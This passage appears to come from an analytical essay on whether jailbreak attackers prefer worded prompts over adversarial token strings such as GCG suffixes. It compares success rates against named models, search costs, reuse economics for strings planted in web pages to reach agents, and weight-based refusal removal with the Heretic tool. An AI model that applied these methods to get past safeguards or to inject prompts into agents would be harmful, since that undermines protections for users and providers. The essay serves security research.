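A fourth test included other companies' models and used 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked on many models. Without added safeguards, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. If every attempt against Sol had the same independent 3.1% chance, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time, so the successes must have been concentrated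 in some scenarios.

Anthropic doesn't report whether any of the attacks in these four tests used unreadable strings, so the results show how well Opus 5 resists prompt injection in general, but not whether unreadable strings or readable words work better against it.

### Do attackers prefer words because words are cheaper?

Researchers often attribute the popularity of worded attacks to their efficiency. Xu and colleagues argue that attacks on whole prompts need fewer queries and less computing than token-level ones, and their own figures support this. On Llama 3 8B, the string-and-template attack used more than twice as many tokens per success as PAIR and about 50 times as many as ReNeLLM. A full GCG search would probably use more still. It tests about 256,000 suffixes, so at 50 tokens per test it would process almost 13 million tokens. The attacker would run these tests on their own hardware,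 so the cost isn't directly comparable with the cost of querying a paid service.

The attacker's access to the model also matters. GCG needs the model's weights, and an attacker who has them can often remove the refusals directly. The Indian Express describes a tool called Heretic that does this with very little effort. An adversarial string is still useful against an open-weight model that someone else runs, because the attacker can't alter that copy but can search for a string on an identical one.

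Strings could become cheaper if attackers reuse them. Suppose finding a string costs S, the attacker uses it n times at a cost of c each, and it works with probability p. The cost per success is then

(S/n + c) / p

If the search costs $100, each use costs one cent and the string works half the time, each success costs about $20 over ten uses and four cents over 10,000. A string hidden in a popular web page could reach thousands of agents, so reuse may matter most in prompt injection. But the cost falls this far only if the string works across those agents and nobody blocks it. Worded attacks are reusable too, and some need no search.

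Better search methods, such as those in *Claudini*, could lower S for attackers who have the model's weights. Zhu and colleagues show that automated search can also get past deployed safeguards without access to the weights. But language models make worded attacks easier to produce too. In the poetry study, one model rewrote 1,200 requests automatically. A drop in the effort needed to find strings would therefore count against the common view only if it were faster than the drop for worded attacks.

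Other evidence about price is too vague to show which kind of attack is cheaper. According to The Indian Express, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 in 2025 to get harmful replies from six AI models. The article doesn't identify their method, so the figure shows only that some jailbreaks are cheap.

None of these figures shows what attackers prefer. People may choose words because they are easy to write, share and adapt, even where a string would cost less. Published examples may also be unrepresentative, since some people keep their jailbreaks secret. Providers could test the claim by counting each type of attack in their records, including those their filters blocked. They would have evidence against it if strings were common among attackers who could have used words, or if strings got useful answers at a lower cost than words did, for the same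 requests to the same deployed model.
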